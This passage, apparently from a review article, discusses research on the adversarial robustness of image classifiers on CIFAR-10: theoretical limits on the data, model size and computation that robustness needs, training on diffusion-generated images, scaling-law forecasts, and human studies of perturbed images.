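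For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. The theorem gives only a rate of growth, and for much simpler data than photographs, so 55 isn't an estimate of how many times more images CIFAR-10 needs. But Schmidt and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy.

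This problem doesn't arise when every value in the data is exactly 1 or −1, because a classifier can round away any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough again. Adding a similar rounding step to a network for handwritten digits greatly reduced the number of images it needed, but the step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### How much data could it take?

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a task where the amount of data needed grows exponentially with d, the number of values in each input. Every value but the last is randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last value is tiny and has the same sign as the label.

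A classifier that reads the last value is always right on unaltered inputs. An attacker can erase that value, so a robust classifier has to use the table. For 50,000 training examples, the proof uses inputs of 23 values, which gives a table with about 4.2 million entries. The examples reveal at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can only guess the rest. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6% on average, although anyone with the whole table could build a perfect robust classifier.

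To see whether photographs have a similar structure, Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each. They trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network like LipNeXt on selected directions. The table gives their results on test images:

| Directions kept | Share of the variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 0.14, 1-Lipschitz network |
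|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| First 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| First 16 and all after 512 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

Directions with only 2% of the variance are enough for 85% standard accuracy, but a small change to the image can overwrite them. They are an example of the predictive but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues proposed. The first 16 directions correspond to the table. A 1-Lipschitz network trained on only these directions, without the usual cropping and flipping of images, reached 97% certified accuracy on the training images but generalised poorly to new ones.

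Prach and Lampert also trained on parts of CIFAR-10 while keeping the total amount of training constant. Every time they doubled the number of images, certified accuracy rose by about five points. Training for longer on the same images helped much less.

Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of data is the main limit on robustness. They calculate that a typical test image would have a training image within a distance of about 1 only if there were at least 10³¹ training images. But that figure applies to a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image, and networks do far better than that with the data they have. Prach and Lampert cite a 1-Lipschitz network that reached 78.1% certified accuracy with the help of one million generated images. They have proved that robust learning can need an impossible amount of data, but they have not proved that this is true for CIFAR-10.

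### Does robustness require larger networks?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network may have to be very large to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For n training examples with d values each and a network with p weights, L is at least of the order of:

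√(nd/p)

About n weights are enough to fit n examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. The proof uses concentration of measure, the effect behind the geometric theorems:

1. In a space with many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. If the labels are random, the chance that one particular function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
2. A network with p weights can represent roughly eᵖ functions that differ noticeably.
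3. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which is the same as the formula above.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are concentrated, that the labels are partly random, and that the network fits the labels closely enough to fit some of that randomness.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a good robust network would need at least 10 to 100 billion weights, while networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. They call this kind of estimate "highly speculative", partly because it depends on a guess about how many dimensions photographs really vary in.

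Network size seems to matter less on CIFAR-10. There, nd is at most about 154 million (50,000 training images times 3,072 dimensions), which is below the 267 million weights of the 2023 record-holder. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network that fitted nearly all the training images with certificates for ℓ2 changes of up to 1. The network was therefore large enough for its training data, but it did much worse on test images. Training on generated images raises n, which would also raise the required network size.

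The law also weakens without its assumption that inputs are concentrated. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that about n weights may then be enough. The lower limit on L then grows only as n^(1/d), which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so it rules out almost nothing. In *Does Order Matter* (2026), More, Das and colleagues connected this limit to the gap between robust performance on training and test data, a link that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. The limit grew at the same rate in their main analysis.

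### Could robust learning be too hard to compute?

Bubeck and colleagues argued that computation is a more likely obstacle than data. If a robust classifier is among M candidates, a learner with unlimited time can test every candidate on the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only as the logarithm of M. In the Gaussian task from Schmidt and colleagues, there are about 2ᵈ candidates, so about d examples are enough. Prach and Lampert's task is consistent with this, because a table of 4.2 million entries can be filled in so many ways that even the logarithm of M is in the millions.

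But no computer can test 2ᵈ candidates when d is in the thousands, and a faster method may not exist. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a linear classifier is accurate, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier. The signal a robust classifier needs lies in a few randomly chosen directions in the d-dimensional input space. The two classes are far apart along these directions, but their averages, variances and many higher-order statistics match those of noise.

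Most learning methods, including gradient descent, work from averages over the data. Bubeck and colleagues proved that for some tasks, any such method would need exponentially many averages to learn a robust classifier. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) later based a similar result on a standard cryptographic assumption. In its task, a classifier exists that withstands changes about as large as the examples themselves, but finding it is computationally hard. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) gives more tasks in which robust learning takes exponentially longer than ordinary learning.

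In these tasks, fast methods do essentially no better than guessing. CIFAR-10 is clearly different, since adversarial training already reaches 74% robust accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Photographs could still contain some robust features that are easy to learn and others that are practically impossible to find, but nobody has shown this.

### Making more images

The best network of 2020 had a robust accuracy of 65.87% when it trained on extra photographs from outside CIFAR-10, but only 57.14% without them. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, made up this difference with artificial images:

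1. Train a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Generate millions of new images with the diffusion model and label them with the classifier.
3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images.

Robust accuracy rose to 66.10%, even though the generated images contain no information that wasn't already in the original 50,000. An ordinary classifier can learn from those 50,000 to label new images with about 95% accuracy, while a robust one can't. The generated images help because they let adversarial training use the ordinary classifier's labels for millions of new images.

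Gowal and colleagues worked out that, for a large enough network, training on generated images should succeed if the ordinary classifier labels realistic images correctly and the generator can produce any realistic image without producing adversarial examples for that classifier. Even very blurry images, drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class, added 0.93 points.

Better images help more, though. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues switched to a newer diffusion model and kept the training method almost unchanged. People can't tell the two models' images apart, but a mid-sized network trained on one million of the new images was as robust as an earlier network trained on 100 million of the old ones. The largest network scored 65.54% with one million images, 67.92% with five million and 70.69% with 50 million. Longer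 training accounts for some of that rise.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by training the same transformer for the same time on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.85% with real images only and 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one.

### What happens without extra images?

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) tested more than twenty versions of adversarial training, most of which save time by replacing PGD with a single gradient step. It used each version to train the same small network for 100 passes over CIFAR-10, without extra or generated images, but computing time ranged from half an hour to almost two hours.

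PGD training with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights, had the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at 50.49%. Plain PGD training scored 44.33%, almost the same as the 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues. Several single-step methods came within 0.6 points of the best score in less than half the time.

With a small network and no extra images, the best of these methods gained about six points over the 2017 network, while the record rose by thirty. This suggests that most of the record's rise came from data and scale. The benchmark isn't conclusive, because it mostly covers fast methods and leaves out many others that might do better.

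Pan and Yao also warn that training on hundreds of millions of generated images may inflate robustness scores, because the training set may come to resemble the test set too closely.

### Does scale help without adversarial training?

Models that combine images and text train on far more data than any CIFAR-10 classifier, usually without adversarial training. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, yet the regions it assigns to captions are about as high-dimensional as those of ordinary networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

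Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD to attack two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. The attacks made both less accurate. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when the perturbations were large.

The two models differ in both design and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Newer models may also be more robust. But training on a huge amount of data was not enough to make either model robust.

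### How far would scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues produced the most detailed forecast. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

loss = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the generated images, measured by a score called FID, which is zero when the images match real ones statistically. With the fitted values, the formula becomes:

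loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 (1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 (1 + FID)^0.16

A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The formula also predicted the loss accurately for two sets of generated images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

They used it to choose better combinations of network size and data. The 2023 record-holder was too large for the amount of data it trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, about a point higher. With more computation, they trained the 73.71% record-holder on 300 million different generated images, repeating some, and added one real image for every seven generated ones.

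Because the exponents are small, halving the part of the loss that scaling can remove takes about 18 times as many weights and 20 times as many images, or roughly 370 times as much computation.

The formula also predicts a maximum robust accuracy of about 90%, corresponding to a loss of 0.48, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computing power. With images from the best generator that Bartoldson and colleagues used, which had an FID of 1.65, accuracy levels off at about 84%, so reaching 90% would require better generators.

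Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with perfect images. That would keep 25,000 high-end graphics processors busy for about 3,000 years. The record-holder needed just over 10²¹ operations. According to the fitted formula, the best use of 10³⁰ operations would be to train a network with about 3 trillion weights on 45 trillion images, and it would score about 89%.

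These figures extrapolate far beyond the data. The runs used one family of convolutional networks and one training method, and a different formula that fitted the same runs well puts the ceiling at about 87%. Better designs can also reduce the computation needed. Wu and colleagues' mid-sized transformer slightly outscored the 2023 record-holder after equally long training, with 44% less computation per image. But a saving of this size is tiny compared with a billionfold shortfall. The forecast is therefore evidence against the idea that scale alone would close the gap, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient training methods and better network designs.

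### Images that fool people too

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues ran the human study mentioned earlier on the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their record-holding classifier. GPT-4 and three members of the research team labelled the altered images, and the three people also labelled the originals.

The people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly on average. If they had labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, very close to the formula's ceiling. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%. The people also mislabelled about a third as many of the original images, so the attack didn't cause all their mistakes.

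Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, and Bartoldson and colleagues could often see a clear picture of it. The remaining invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

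Three labellers from the research team are a very small sample, but other experiments also suggest that small perturbations can mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues in which pictures altered to fool ordinary networks also lowered people's accuracy when shown only briefly. People generally weren't fooled when they had enough time.

In a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs fooled people, and worked better when they were designed to attack a robust network. This makes sense if a robust network relies on much the same features as people do, because an attack then has to change features that affect what people see.

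Adversarial training with a fixed perturbation budget can therefore teach a network the wrong behaviour. If a change of 8/255 makes a faint bird disappear against a pale sky, the network is trained to label the empty sky "bird". Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create such invalid images, which no longer match their labels. They propose removing these images from the benchmark and designing attacks that leave the original object recognisable.

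Removing the 727 invalid images raises the record-holding model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.
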